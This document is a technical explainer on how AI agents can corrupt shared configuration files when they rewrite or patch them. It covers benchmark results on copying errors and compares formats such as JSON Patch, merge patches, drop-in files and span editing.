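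Simple scripts often lack such checks. Lutterkort describes files that set shell variables, where `#` usually starts a comment. A script that deletes everything after `#` will read `V=x#y` as `V=x`, even though that `#` is part of the value. If the script then saves what it read, it changes the setting.

Augeas needs a lens for each format, and in 2008 it could not handle formats that allow nesting to any depth, such as the main settings file of the Apache web server. It has since gained support for nested formats, including JSON. Other libraries, such as ruamel.yaml for YAML and tomlkit for TOML, preserve comments and most of the layout when a program edits a file. An agent that can run code can use any of these libraries, but it has to choose one over the standard parser.

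### What happens when the model types the file?

Software that rewrites a configuration file tends to damage it only once. After a serialiser has removed the comments and sorted the keys, loading and saving the file again with the same software usually changes nothing more, but a model can introduce a new error each time it rewrites the file.

When an agent calls a tool that takes a file's full content, the model generates that content one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes probabilities for each token from its context, which includes the file it read earlier, and the surrounding program picks the token. A correct copy is usually by far the most probable continuation, but nothing copies the bytes directly, so the model can skip one of several similar lines, replace an unusual value with a common one, or correct a misspelt key that the service actually uses.

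A simple calculation shows how small risks add up. Let a file contain *n* entries, and let the model miscopy each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them survive *k* rewrites is

P = (1 − *p*)^(*nk*).

If an agent makes an error in one of every 10,000 entries it copies, a single rewrite of a 500-entry file leaves everything intact 95% of the time, but the chance that everything is still intact after twenty rewrites is only 37%.

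| Chance of miscopying an entry | 500 entries intact after 1 rewrite | 500 entries intact after 20 rewrites |
| --: | --: | --: |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | less than 0.01% |

These error rates are hypothetical. For the whole file to have a 99% chance of staying intact through twenty rewrites, the model could miscopy no more than about one entry in a million. Even at one error in 10,000, the three settings in `settings.json` would all survive twenty rewrites 99.4% of the time.

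At the same error rate, twenty rewrites of the 500-entry file have a 63% chance of damaging at least one entry, and the service may depend on that entry. An average can hide this risk, because the rewrites damage only about one entry on average, which leaves 99.8% of the file correct.

### What DELEGATE-52 measured

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports the most extensive measurements of this kind of damage. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python code. Each of its 310 sets of materials is built around a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and includes related but irrelevant documents.

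Checking thousands of edits by hand would be expensive, so the benchmark uses edits that can be undone. In one task, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original accounts. The researchers chained ten such pairs, for 20 interactions in all, and compared the document with the original after each pair.

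A separate program for each field parses both documents and scores their similarity. It ignores differences that don't change the meaning, such as writing 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms, but lowers the score if 200 grams becomes 800. All 19 models the researchers tested lost content.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with at least one sudden loss |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
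| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7% | 66.1% | 61% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9% | 49.5% | 80% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96% |

The three best models lost a quarter of the content on average, and the 19 models together lost half. Current models probably do better. Scores rose quickly, from 14.7% for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5% for the March 2026 version of GPT 5.4, and the tests include none of the models released since the paper appeared in April 2026.

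A sudden loss in the table is a pair of edits that lowered the score by at least ten points. Such losses account for more than 80% of the damage for every model tested. Many pairs of edits left the document almost perfect, and a few ruined a large part of it.

The calculation above assumes independent errors, so it describes this pattern badly. Suppose errors in the 500-entry file come in blocks of 50 instead of singly, with the same average number of damaged entries per rewrite. Then one rewrite in 1,000 causes damage instead of one in 20, and the file has a 98% chance of surviving twenty rewrites intact. But each damaging rewrite affects a tenth of the file.

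The kind of damage also depends on the model. In the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, over 70% of the loss was missing content, which a drop in the file's length can reveal. In Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, about a quarter of the loss was missing content. The rest was still there but wrong, so counting lines or entries would not find it.

Python was the main exception, where 17 of the 19 models met the researchers' standard, scoring at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports an average loss of under 1% in Python. Models also generally did better with repetitive, numerical and heavily punctuated documents than with ordinary prose. Many configuration files have these features, which is a reason for some optimism.

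There is little direct evidence on configuration. Laban and colleagues report that GPT 5.2 averaged 95.6% in a category called "Code & Configuration" after a single pair of edits, compared with 97.3% for science and engineering and 89.9% for everyday documents. "Code & Configuration" also includes spreadsheets and Python, so the average does not measure separately how well the model handles JSON or YAML settings.

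### Why tools did not help in these tests

In the main experiment, models had no tools and wrote out the changed documents directly. Laban and colleagues also gave four models basic tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python. All four did worse with the tools, even though a program can copy unchanged text exactly. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 68.3% with tools, down from 71.5% without them, and GPT 4.1 scored 40.4%, down from 49.5%.

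The researchers offer two explanations. Using tools gave the models two to five times as much input, and models handle long inputs less reliably. The tasks also required understanding the text, so a short program could rarely complete them. GPT 4.1 made 10% of its edits with code alone, and GPT 5.4 made 45%. For the rest, the models mostly wrote the files out directly.

For shared configuration, the tools the models were given matter more than the drop in scores. The only dedicated editing tool replaced the whole file, and there was no equivalent of Claude Code's Edit tool. A model could make a targeted change with a Python script, but the harness cut the script's printed output at 10,000 characters, so a model that printed a long file would see only part of it. The experiment therefore shows that whole-file writes remain risky inside an agent, but it does not measure how much a partial-edit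 tool would help. Microsoft Research cautions that the set-up does not represent production systems, which can add checks and specialised tools.

### How far the results apply to a one-value edit

Splitting a set of accounts and putting it back together is much harder than changing a value from 30 to 60. Every DELEGATE-52 task transforms existing content throughout the document, and the researchers excluded edits that only add to it. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often a model damages the rest of a file while changing one value, so its scores cannot be used as *p* in the survival calculation.

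Several of its results suggest that the rate for small edits is lower. Tasks that rearranged a whole document, such as splitting and merging, went worse than local text edits, although the correlations were weak. GPT 5.4 also kept more of the content when it performed and undid the same edit ten times (about 88%) than when the tasks varied (67%). An agent that adjusts the same few settings every week is closer to the repetitive case.

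GPT 5.4 lost much more of the content in longer documents. In a separate test on five kinds of document, without the irrelevant material, it kept 91% of a 1,000-token document after 20 interactions but only 60% of a 10,000-token one. `settings.json` has a few dozen tokens, but an access policy for a large organisation can have thousands, and one wrong entry in it can give the wrong person access.

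Other features of the benchmark make it too lenient for configuration. Because the scoring is based on meaning, it can miss lost comments and changed layout, which format-preserving editors are designed to prevent. In about one step in six, models also made only part of the requested edit, which probably made those edits easier to undo and raised the scores. A standard of 98% may suit a long document but not a settings file, because a 500-entry file could pass with ten entries wrong if every entry counted equally.

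Tests in which a model has to change one field in a Kubernetes file are closer to what the operator requests. These tests have to check both that the new value is correct and that everything else in the file has stayed the same.

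## What changes when the agent sends only its edit?

An agent that has to raise the timeout can send a patch, a message that states only the change to be made, without sending the host list. The system that holds the document then applies the patch to the current version. Suppose a small server now holds the contents of `settings.json`, and both the agent and the deployment script change them by sending it requests.

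| Time | Request | Settings afterwards |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 10:00 | Agent reads the document | timeout 30; hosts a, b |
| 10:01 | Script adds `c.example` | timeout 30; hosts a, b, c |
| 10:02 | Agent sends `{"timeout": 60}` | timeout 60; hosts a, b, c |

The agent's copy is as stale as before, but `c.example` survives because the server applied the edit to its own document. The agent can now overwrite another writer's change only if that change was also to the timeout. If other writers change the document six times an hour but the timeout only once an hour, the chance of a collision in a two-minute window falls from 18% to 3%.

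The model also has less text to get wrong. The patch has 15 characters and the whole file has 76, and the difference grows as the file gets longer. At one error in 10,000 entries, a 500-entry file had a 37% chance of containing no errors after twenty rewrites. Twenty one-entry patches contain only twenty entries, so at the same error rate there would be a 99.8% chance that all of them are correct. The error rate for patches may differ, because writing a patch is a different task from copying a file.

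### Why the server has to apply the patch

In HTTP, the protocol that web services use, a PUT request replaces the stored document with the one it contains, while a PATCH request contains instructions for changing the stored document. *PATCH Method for HTTP* (Dusseault and Snell, 2010) requires the server to carry out all the instructions in a patch or none of them, and never to give another reader a half-changed document. The server thus performs the read-modify-write itself, as one atomic operation.

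A command that appears to change one setting may still send the whole document. For example, `settings set timeout 60` might send a PATCH request with one key, or it might download the document, change the timeout on the agent's machine and upload everything with PUT. The second version doesn't protect against lost updates, because the upload deletes any host the script has added since the download.

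A command that downloads a fresh copy keeps the conflict window short, perhaps under a second, but one that works from a copy saved earlier in the session can leave it open for hours. An agent that uses a software library to patch its own copy, then writes back the result, has the same problem. A developer can't tell which kind a command is from its name and arguments, and has to check its code or the requests it sends.

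Servers don't have to support PATCH. Those that do can list in their replies the patch formats they accept. Two formats are common for JSON.

### JSON Merge Patch

A patch in the first format, JSON Merge Patch (RFC 7396), looks like a fragment of the document. The message `{"timeout": 60}` is a complete merge patch. Hoffman and Snell (2014), in *JSON Merge Patch*, define its effect with a short recursive procedure, which could look like this in Python:

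```python
def merge(old, patch):
    if not isinstance(patch, dict):
        return patch
    new = dict(old) if isinstance(old, dict) else {}
    for key, value in patch.items():
        if value is None:
            new.pop(key, None)
        else:
            new[key] = merge(new.get(key), value)
    return new
```

A `dict` in Python corresponds to an object in JSON, a set of keys and values in braces. If the patch is an object, the procedure goes through its keys. It deletes any key that the patch sets to null (`None` in Python). For any other key in the patch, it repeats the procedure on the value under that key, so a patch can change settings nested several levels down. Keys that the patch leaves out keep their values. A patch of any other type, such as a number or a list, replaces the existing value.

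| Merge patch | Effect on the settings |
| :-- | :-- |
| `{"timeout": 60}` | Sets the timeout to 60 |
| `{"debug": null}` | Deletes the debug setting |
| `{"timout": 60}` | Adds a misspelt key and leaves the timeout at 30 |
| `{"allowed_hosts": ["d.example"]}` | Replaces all the hosts with `d.example` |
| `60` | Replaces the entire document with the number 60 |

Because null means deletion, a merge patch can't set a value to null. If a service uses null for "no time limit", `{"timeout": null}` removes the key instead, and the service may return to its default limit. An agent that includes every key in its patch, using null to mean "no change", deletes the settings it meant to keep.

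Lists cause more trouble in shared configuration, because a merge patch can only replace them whole. Say the operator also wants a new host, `d.example`, and the agent read the list before the script added `c.example`. The agent sends this patch:

```json
{"allowed_hosts": ["a.example", "b.example", "d.example"]}
```

The server replaces the list, and `c.example` disappears. The other two settings are safe, but an update to the list is still lost, as before. An agent can lose the host even when it changes only the timeout. A whole document is also a valid merge patch, so if the agent sends its full edited copy through the patch interface, it overwrites the current list with the old one.

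Storing the hosts as keys avoids this. If the document held `{"a.example": true, "b.example": true}` in place of the list, the agent could add a host by sending `{"allowed_hosts": {"d.example": true}}`. But the service would have to support the new layout, and an object doesn't suit a list whose order matters.

A merge patch doesn't guarantee that the server will preserve the rest of the file exactly, either. Hoffman and Snell define the operation on values, not text, so the server may change spacing, reorder keys or lose digits that its software can't store. A server that rounds large integers can corrupt an account number that wasn't in the patch.

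### JSON Patch

The other format, JSON Patch (RFC 6902), is a list of operations that the server carries out in order. Bryan and Nottingham (2013), in *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Patch*, define six of them: add, remove, replace, move, copy and test. Each operation has a path to the place it affects. The path `/timeout` leads to the timeout, and `/allowed_hosts/0` leads to the first host, because positions count from zero. A hyphen instead of a number stands for the end of the list. The following patch makes both of the operator's changes:

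```json
[
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/timeout", "value": 60},
  {"op": "add", "path": "/allowed_hosts/-", "value": "d.example"}
]
```

The server appends `d.example` to the list it holds at that moment, so `c.example` stays in the list. The `replace` operation also catches some spelling mistakes because it fails if its target doesn't exist, but an `add` at `/timout` would create the misspelt key, as a merge patch would.

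Adding two hosts takes two `add` operations, because if a single `add` contains a list, the server inserts that list as one element inside the old list. In the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2018), a reader reported this behaviour as a mistake in the standard, and the reviewer rejected the report. An agent could easily make the same assumption as that reader and send both hosts in one `add`, and the service might then fail to read its host list.

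Positions are also less reliable than names. In the next example, an attacker has taken over `b.example` and the operator asks the agent to remove it. The agent read the list when `b.example` was at position 1, so it sends a request to remove `/allowed_hosts/1`. Meanwhile, the script has put `c.example` at the front.

| Position | List the agent read | List when the patch arrives | List afterwards |
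| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 0 | `a.example` | `c.example` | `c.example` |
| 1 | `b.example` | `a.example` | `b.example` |
| 2 | | `b.example` | |

The server removes `a.example`, leaves the attacker's host on the list and reports success. An agent can make this mistake even when it is the only writer, because each operation in a patch applies to the list left by the previous one. If a patch removes position 0 and then position 1 from the list a, b, c, it deletes a and c.

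The `test` operation guards against a shifted list. It compares the value at a path with an expected value:

```json
[
  {"op": "test", "path": "/allowed_hosts/1", "value": "b.example"},
  {"op": "remove", "path": "/allowed_hosts/1"}
]
```

If position 1 no longer holds `b.example`, the test fails and the server rejects the whole patch. The agent has to read the list again and find the new position. A failed test at the end of a patch also cancels the operations before it, because HTTP requires the server to apply a patch completely or not at all. A program that applies JSON Patch to a local file has to ensure this itself, for instance by editing a copy and saving it only if every operation succeeds.

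Dusseault and Snell warn that colliding patches can do more damage than colliding whole-document writes when the patch format depends on a known starting point, for example because it refers to list items by position. They recommend sending such patches with a version token, so that the server refuses them if the document has changed at all. A test is narrower, so an agent that tests only the host it wants to remove can go ahead even if somebody has changed the debug setting. But a test can check only whether two values are equal, so it can't check, for example, that the list does not yet contain `d.example`.

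### Giving each entry its own place

A service can also offer a separate call for adding or removing one entry. Google's *Repeated fields*, a design rule for web interfaces, recommends such calls when changes to a list must be atomic. The standard update call replaces the whole list. Google considers this acceptable for lists of fewer than about ten entries if simultaneous writes are not a concern or a version check guards against them. A call to remove `b.example` identifies the host by its value, so it works wherever the host is in the list.

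Calls like these are easier to monitor, audit and secure than one flexible update call, according to Protobuf's *API Best Practices*, though having many of them makes an interface harder to learn. An agent also has to keep each call's description in its context.

Other systems put each entry in its own file. Debian, a Linux distribution, keeps its main table of scheduled jobs in `/etc/crontab`, and cron treats the files in `/etc/cron.d` as additions to that table, as Debian Wiki's *Time-based job scheduling in Debian (cron and friends)* (2019) explains. *The Operating System*, a chapter of Debian's policy manual, forbids software packages from modifying the main table or users' own crontabs. A package that needs a job to run at a specific time must install a file in `/etc/cron.d`, normally named after the package.

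An agent with permission to write to this drop-in directory can do the same. It creates `/etc/cron.d/nightly-backup` to schedule a backup and deletes that file to cancel it. It never has to read or copy anyone else's jobs, and it can overwrite one only by choosing a file name already in use.

Drop-in files have their own pitfalls. Cron on Debian ignores a file whose name contains a full stop or a plus sign. If the agent calls its file `nightly-backup.cron`, the write succeeds but the backup never runs. Each line in the file also needs a user name before the command, unlike a line in a user's own crontab. If the agent copies a line from a user's crontab without adding the user name, cron reads the first word of the command as the user name.

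Separate files can still contain conflicting settings. systemd starts and manages services on most Linux systems, and its *standard-conf.xml* also recommends drop-in files over changes to the main configuration file. If two files set the same single-value option, systemd uses the one whose file name comes last alphabetically. If the service in the running example worked this way, the agent could set the timeout to 60 in `50-agent.conf`, but the service would keep using 30 if `90-deploy.conf` set that value. Both files would be intact, and the agent would still see 60 when it reread its own file. To confirm the change, it would have to query the service for the timeout in effect.

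### How Amazon EKS replaced one shared document

Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS) runs Kubernetes clusters for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Customers used to control access to a cluster through one shared object, the `aws-auth` ConfigMap. A ConfigMap stores settings as text under named keys, and AWS's *Grant IAM users access to Kubernetes with a ConfigMap* shows that the key `mapRoles` holds the entries for all roles. In shortened form, it could look like this:

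```yaml
data:
  mapRoles: |
    - rolearn: arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/machines
      groups: [system:bootstrappers, system:nodes]
    - rolearn: arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/viewer
      groups: [viewers]
```

The vertical bar turns everything below it into a single string. JSON Merge Patch and JSON Patch both treat a string as one value, so neither can change just one role inside it. To give one more role access, an agent has to send the entries for all the others as well.

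The risk extends beyond the other users, because the first entry in the example lets the cluster's own machines join it. AWS warns that a badly formatted ConfigMap can make customers lose access to their cluster, and according to AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, all users and roles might lose access permanently.

AWS recommends editing the ConfigMap with a tool such as `eksctl`, which has a command to add one role. The model then doesn't have to reproduce the other entries. The tool still has to replace the whole string, so it works like the client that downloads a document, patches it locally and uploads the result.

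AWS has since deprecated the ConfigMap in favour of access entries, which are separate records for each user or role. A request to create one, as AWS's *CreateAccessEntry* documents it, needs only the cluster's name in the address and the identifier of the user or role in the body:

```json
{"principalArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/deployer"}
```

Two agents that add different roles now write to different records. If both add the same role, EKS prevents a duplicate by allowing only one entry per identifier. It also validates each entry before applying it. According to AWS's *Cluster access management*, the new design helps prevent accidental deletions and syntax errors that could lock users out. AWS's *A deep dive into simplified Amazon EKS access management controls* explains that if a mistake does lock them out, an administrator with the right permissions can restore access through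 EKS without first getting into the cluster.

A drawback of separate records is that giving a role access can now take two calls. The request above creates an entry but attaches no permissions to it. A second call can attach a policy, such as one that lets the role view the cluster but not change it. If the agent stops after the first call, the role has an entry without the intended permissions.

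Moving from the ConfigMap to access entries creates further risks. A cluster can use either or both, but a customer who has moved towards access entries can't switch back. While both are active, an access entry overrides the ConfigMap's entry for the same role, so an agent that edits that role in the ConfigMap gets a success message even though the role's access stays the same.

Removing access is harder still. If the agent deletes only the access entry, EKS goes back to the role's old entry in the ConfigMap, so the agent has to delete both. EKS created some ConfigMap entries for the cluster's machines, and AWS warns that the cluster won't work properly if someone removes these before equivalent access entries exist.

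### What happens when the agent sends an edit twice?

Dusseault and Snell suggest reading the document again if the reply to a patch gets lost, to find out whether the server applied the patch. An agent that retries without checking may apply the edit twice, and the result depends on the kind of edit.

| Edit | Result after two attempts |
| :-- | :-- |
| Merge patch that sets the timeout to 60 | The timeout is 60 |
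| JSON Patch that appends `d.example` | The list contains `d.example` twice |
| JSON Patch that removes position 0 | Two different hosts are gone |
| Write to `/etc/cron.d/nightly-backup` | There is one backup job |
| Google-style call that adds `d.example` | The list contains `d.example` once, and the second call returns an error |

A duplicate host probably does no harm, but a duplicate line in a crontab runs the backup twice. A fixed file name prevents this because the second write replaces the first with the same content, whereas a name that includes the current time would create a second file. With the Google-style call, the error means only that the host is already on the list. The agent can't tell whether its own first attempt or another process added it, but that rarely matters for a list of permitted hosts.

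Retrying a one-key patch can undo someone else's change, just as retrying a whole-document write can. If an agent sends a patch that sets a timeout to 60, and a colleague raises the timeout to 90 before the agent retries, the retry puts it back to 60.

An idempotency key can prevent both the duplicate and this reversal. The client creates a unique identifier for the edit and sends it with the first attempt and every retry. The server stores the identifier with its reply. If another request arrives with the same identifier, the server returns the stored reply without changing the document, so the timeout stays at 90. This works only while the server keeps the identifier.

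In *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, Jena and Dalal (2023) proposed a standard way to send idempotency keys with PATCH and other requests that are unsafe to repeat. The draft has expired, and services have their own versions. EKS, for example, accepts a `clientRequestToken` when a client creates an access entry. AWS's Python library fills in the token if the caller doesn't supply one (AWS, *create_access_entry*).

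Idempotency keys that a library creates automatically may not cover an agent's retries. The library can reuse a key when it retries a request internally, but if the model responds to a timeout by calling the tool again, the library may create a new key. The program that runs the agent can avoid this by creating one key for each intended change and reusing it until the change succeeds or the agent gives up. The program then has to distinguish a retry from a deliberate second edit, such as a second request to increase a setting by ten seconds.

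### Can simultaneous edits simply merge?

With conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), writers don't need a central server to put their edits in order. Each writer changes its own copy, and the copies merge later. The simplest example is a set that only grows, where merging means taking the union. If the script adds `c.example` to one copy and the agent adds `d.example` to another, the merged set is

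{a, b, c} ∪ {a, b, d} = {a, b, c, d}.

The order of merging doesn't affect the result, and merging the same copy twice adds nothing, so retries are safe too.

Removing an entry needs more bookkeeping, because if the agent deletes `b.example` from its copy, a plain union with the script's copy brings the host back. One common design gives every addition a unique tag, and a removal cancels only the tags that the writer has seen. If the original `b.example` has tag 1, the agent might remove tag 1 while the script adds the host again with tag 2. After the merge, `b.example` is still on the list because the agent never saw tag 2. All copies agree on this result, but it is wrong if the agent was removing an attacker's server.

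A single value such as the timeout can't hold two changes at once. If one writer sets it to 60 and another to 90, a CRDT can keep the later write and discard the other, or keep both values until somebody chooses one.

Collaborative editors use CRDT libraries such as Yjs so that people and agents can work on one document at the same time. This requires the agent to send operations, such as "insert `d.example`". If it sends a whole rewritten file, the software has to work out what changed. A stale file without `c.example` looks like a request to delete that host if the software compares it with the current document. Comparing it with the version the agent read avoids this mistake.

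Merged edits can also break a rule that involves several settings, such as the earlier rule that debugging must stay off whenever the list contains an outside host. If the agent sends a merge patch that turns debugging on, and the script sends one to the same server that adds an outside host, the combined result can break the rule. A whole-document write from the agent's old copy would have obeyed the rule, but only by erasing the script's change.

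A server that applies patches can check the result before saving it and refuse the second patch if the check fails. With a CRDT, each independent copy has already accepted its own edit by the time the copies merge, so it is too late to refuse either one. This is a good reason to prefer patches to a CRDT for a settings file that one server owns.

*PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates* (Bai and Cai, 2026) describes a system that adds a check of this kind to agents' edits. The model receives only the part of the data that its task needs and replies with a JSON Patch. Before saving anything, a separate program checks that the patch changes only permitted paths and that the result satisfies the declared rules. If any check fails, the data stays unchanged.

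Bai and Cai also give a condition for deciding in advance whether two agents' steps can run in either order. The condition is that neither step writes anything the other reads or writes. The two changes above fail this condition if both writers read the debug setting and the host list before making their changes. Adding or removing a list element counts as a write to the whole list because it can shift the positions of other elements.

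These checks only enforce rules that someone has written down. They also can't detect a wrong value that the rules allow, so PatchOptic can still accept a patch that adds the wrong host in the correct format.

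## Can a language model be trusted to write the edit?

A model has less to write when it produces a patch, but a short edit can still be wrong. The damage a wrong edit can do depends on how the work is split between the model and ordinary code. There are four common arrangements, shown here with the example of raising the timeout in `settings.json` from 30 to 60.

| Arrangement | What the model writes | What ordinary code does |
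| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Whole-file rewrite | All 76 characters of the new file | Saves them |
| Text edit | The old text and the new text, sometimes with line numbers or nearby lines | Finds the old text and swaps it |
| Structured patch | `{"op": "replace", "path": "/timeout", "value": 60}` | Parses the document, changes the value and usually writes the document out again |
| Named field | The field `timeout` and the value 60 | Finds the characters `30` in the file and replaces only those |

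For a single value, the structured patch and the named field contain almost the same information. But replacing two characters preserves the comments that code can lose when it parses and re-saves a file.

### What happened in 83 edits to Kubernetes files

*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) provides the most direct test. It compares whole-file rewrites, text diffs and named fields on 83 tasks that each change one value in a Kubernetes file, such as a memory limit or the version of a software image. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 received each request in plain words, with a worked example and an instruction to change nothing else. Each task was run with five random seeds, giving 415 runs for each combination of method and model. A program then parsed the old and new files and checked that the target had its new value and every other field was the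 same. It ignored differences in layout.

| Method | Correct, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Correct, Claude Sonnet 5 |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Whole-file rewrite | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| Text diff, applied strictly | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Text diff, with up to two retries | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| Named field, edited by code | 100% | 100% |

Gemini's rewrites differed from the original by 921 lines on average. Sonnet got 405 of its 415 rewrites right. Its ten failures were on six tasks that it got right with other seeds, so one successful trial is weak evidence that the next run of the same request will succeed. In five of those tasks, some runs dropped the field the model was supposed to change. If rewrites fail independently at Sonnet's rate, 30 edits have a 52% chance of producing at least one bad file.

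Rewriting the whole file also takes many more tokens than specifying the change. The main test file has about 9,300 tokens, and the model had to output all of them to change one value, while naming the field and its new value takes 50 to 150. In an early run, Davineni capped the output at 4,000 tokens, which cut Sonnet's files short and gave it a misleading score of 2.4%. An agent can fail in the same way if its output limit is shorter than the file.

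### How a diff ends up in the wrong place

A unified diff, the format Git displays, marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. The header gives line numbers, and unchanged lines around the edit help a program find the place:

```diff
@@ -41,3 +41,3 @@
   requests:
-    cpu: 100m
+    cpu: 200m
     memory: 64Mi
```

A strict program applies a diff only if both the line numbers and the text match the file. Most of the rejected diffs had the right text but the wrong line numbers, so a more tolerant program could apply them. Davineni collected 415 of Sonnet's diffs and applied each one in several ways.

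| How the program applied the diffs | Correct | Wrong, with no error | Rejected |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Strictly | 2.7% | 0% | 97.3% |
| By searching for the text, which had to be unique | 67.5% | 0% | 32.5% |
| With GNU patch, allowing some mismatched context | 82.4% | 14.0% | 3.6% |
| With GNU patch, also ignoring spaces | 76.1% | 20.2% | 3.6% |

GNU patch, a standard Unix tool, applied 96% of the diffs, but about one in seven of those changed the wrong place or damaged a neighbouring setting. These errors are easy to make because Kubernetes files are repetitive. If two services both request `cpu: 100m` and the surrounding lines are identical, the diff above fits either service. Only the line number distinguishes them, and models often get that number wrong. Ignoring spaces increases the risk because indentation determines the structure of a YAML file.

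*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested GNU patch on 640 edits to Python files and found almost no silent errors. The results probably differ from those of the Kubernetes test because of the diffs, since GNU patch relies on the surrounding lines to find where an edit belongs. In Althoubi's test, a program generated diffs with accurate surrounding lines, and the test then shifted or reindented the target file. In the Kubernetes test, Sonnet wrote the diffs, and many had only a single line and no context.

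Edits that relied on line numbers alone, such as "replace lines 40 to 52", did far worse. After a one-line shift, they silently damaged 99.1% of the files. In shared configuration, another writer can cause that shift by adding one line near the top of the file.

Exact search-and-replace caused no silent errors in Althoubi's tests, provided the program rejected edits whose search text occurred more than once. When the program simply took the first match, 2.0% of the edits went to the wrong place. Approximate matching handled most shifts and reindentation, but it silently misplaced 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits that changed several places at once. A stricter version accepted an approximate match only if it was at least 90% similar and clearly better than the next-best match. This version made one silent error in 8,320 trials but applied only 51% of the single edits to altered files,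 compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching.

Exact replacement also partly protects against stale reads. Suppose the agent asks to replace `"timeout": 30` with `"timeout": 60`. If the script has added `c.example`, the old text is still there and the edit works. If a colleague has changed the timeout to 45, the program finds no match, and the agent has to read the file again.

### How a span edit works

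Davineni's named-field method is called span editing, because the code replaces one span of characters. It works as follows:

1. The model names the resource, the field and the new value. It identifies items in a list by name, for example "the container called `server`", and not by position.
2. The code looks for that resource in the repository. If there is none, it refuses. If several match, it prefers the one in the settings for the relevant environment, and otherwise refuses and lists the candidates.
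3. A parser reads the file and records where each value starts and ends. In `settings.json`, the timeout's value occupies positions 12 and 13, counting from zero.
4. If the field doesn't exist, or holds a list or an object instead of a single value, the code refuses.
5. The code writes the new value in the old one's quoting style and puts it between the text before the span and the text after it.

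A short proof shows why the rest of the text can't change. Let *x* be the old text, let the value start at position *s* and end just before position *e*, and let *r* be the text of the new value. The new file is

*y* = *x*[0 : *s*] + *r* + *x*[*e* : end].

The code copies everything before *s* and everything from *e* onwards unchanged, so *x* and *y can differ only in the part between. For the timeout, *s* = 12 and *e* = 14, so the code copies the first 12 characters, writes `60` and copies the remaining 62. This preserves comments, key order and long account numbers. The parser may round a large number when it reads the file, but the code never writes the parser's version back.

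The proof covers only characters, and a file's meaning can change even when the characters outside the edit don't. If the code inserted `60, "retries": 9` as the new value without checking it, the text around it would stay the same, but the file would gain a setting. So the code must check that *r* is a single value. The proof also assumes that *x* is the current file, so a span edit to an outdated copy can still cause a lost update.

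YAML has a feature that exposes another gap:

```yaml
timeout: &wait 30
retry_after: *wait
```

Here `&wait` labels the value 30, and the alias `*wait` reuses it. When a field contains an alias, the span editor follows the alias and edits the line with the labelled value instead. This changes the wrong setting and can leave `*wait` referring to a label that no longer exists.

Davineni found this fault in a separate set of tests for cases the editor should refuse. The editor correctly refused edits involving missing resources, missing fields, missing containers, duplicate names, templates that the parser couldn't read, and fields that hold more than one value. It never refused a valid edit, but it failed to refuse alias cases, so it refused 88.9% of the cases it should have. Parsing the new file before saving it, and comparing every other value with the original, would catch the alias error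 too.

Span editing scored perfectly in the experiment, but the code was given the correct field and value, so the score tests the code and not a model's ability to choose the right field. If an operator wants a higher memory limit and the model names the memory request, the editor will change the wrong setting. About 80 of the 83 tasks also come from one file, so the six unreliable tasks may reflect something peculiar to that file. The editor can only replace single values that already exist, so it can raise the timeout but can't add `d.example` to the host list. The experiment also left out exact string replacement, the method many coding agents use, so it doesn't show how much span editing would improve on those agents.

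### Which formats do coding agents use?

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that several independently developed agents have settled on exact string replacement. But *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) still counted eight different editing strategies among eleven agents in July 2026. Claude Code requires an exact match, while Gemini CLI tries progressively looser matches and, if they all fail, asks a model to repair the edit. OpenCode, an open-source agent, uses a patch format for OpenAI's GPT models and string replacement for most other models.

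Line numbers can be useful if the program checks them against the text. In GitHub Copilot's inline editor, each patch gives a line number and quotes the line. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) classifies a patch as invalid if the first line it deletes doesn't match the line at that number. If the lines have shifted, the patch then usually fails visibly, although it could still match an identical line in the wrong place.

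Small models don't necessarily do better with shorter edits. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on several formats and measured how often the edited code worked.

| Format | Average score on five tests |
| :-- | --: |
| Whole file | 57.1% |
| Diff located by line number, with context | 33.2% |
| Diff located by its text, with context | 54.4% |
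| Replacement of whole functions or similar blocks | 57.3% |

They attribute this to models learning mostly from complete, well-formed code, which makes scattered fragments unnatural for them to write. Replacing whole functions avoids the fragments without repeating the entire file. Training models to choose between this format and a full rewrite cut cost and delay on long files by over 30%, with about the same accuracy. For larger models, *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov and Bogomolov, 2025) found that search-and-replace worked best on most tasks.

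Strict text matching can be expensive even when it prevents silent errors. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) describes agents that can edit named parts of a program, such as a function. Without that tool, the agents had to use string replacement, which often failed because of mismatched spaces and formatting. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points, but its costs rose by 38.7% because it needed more attempts and checks.

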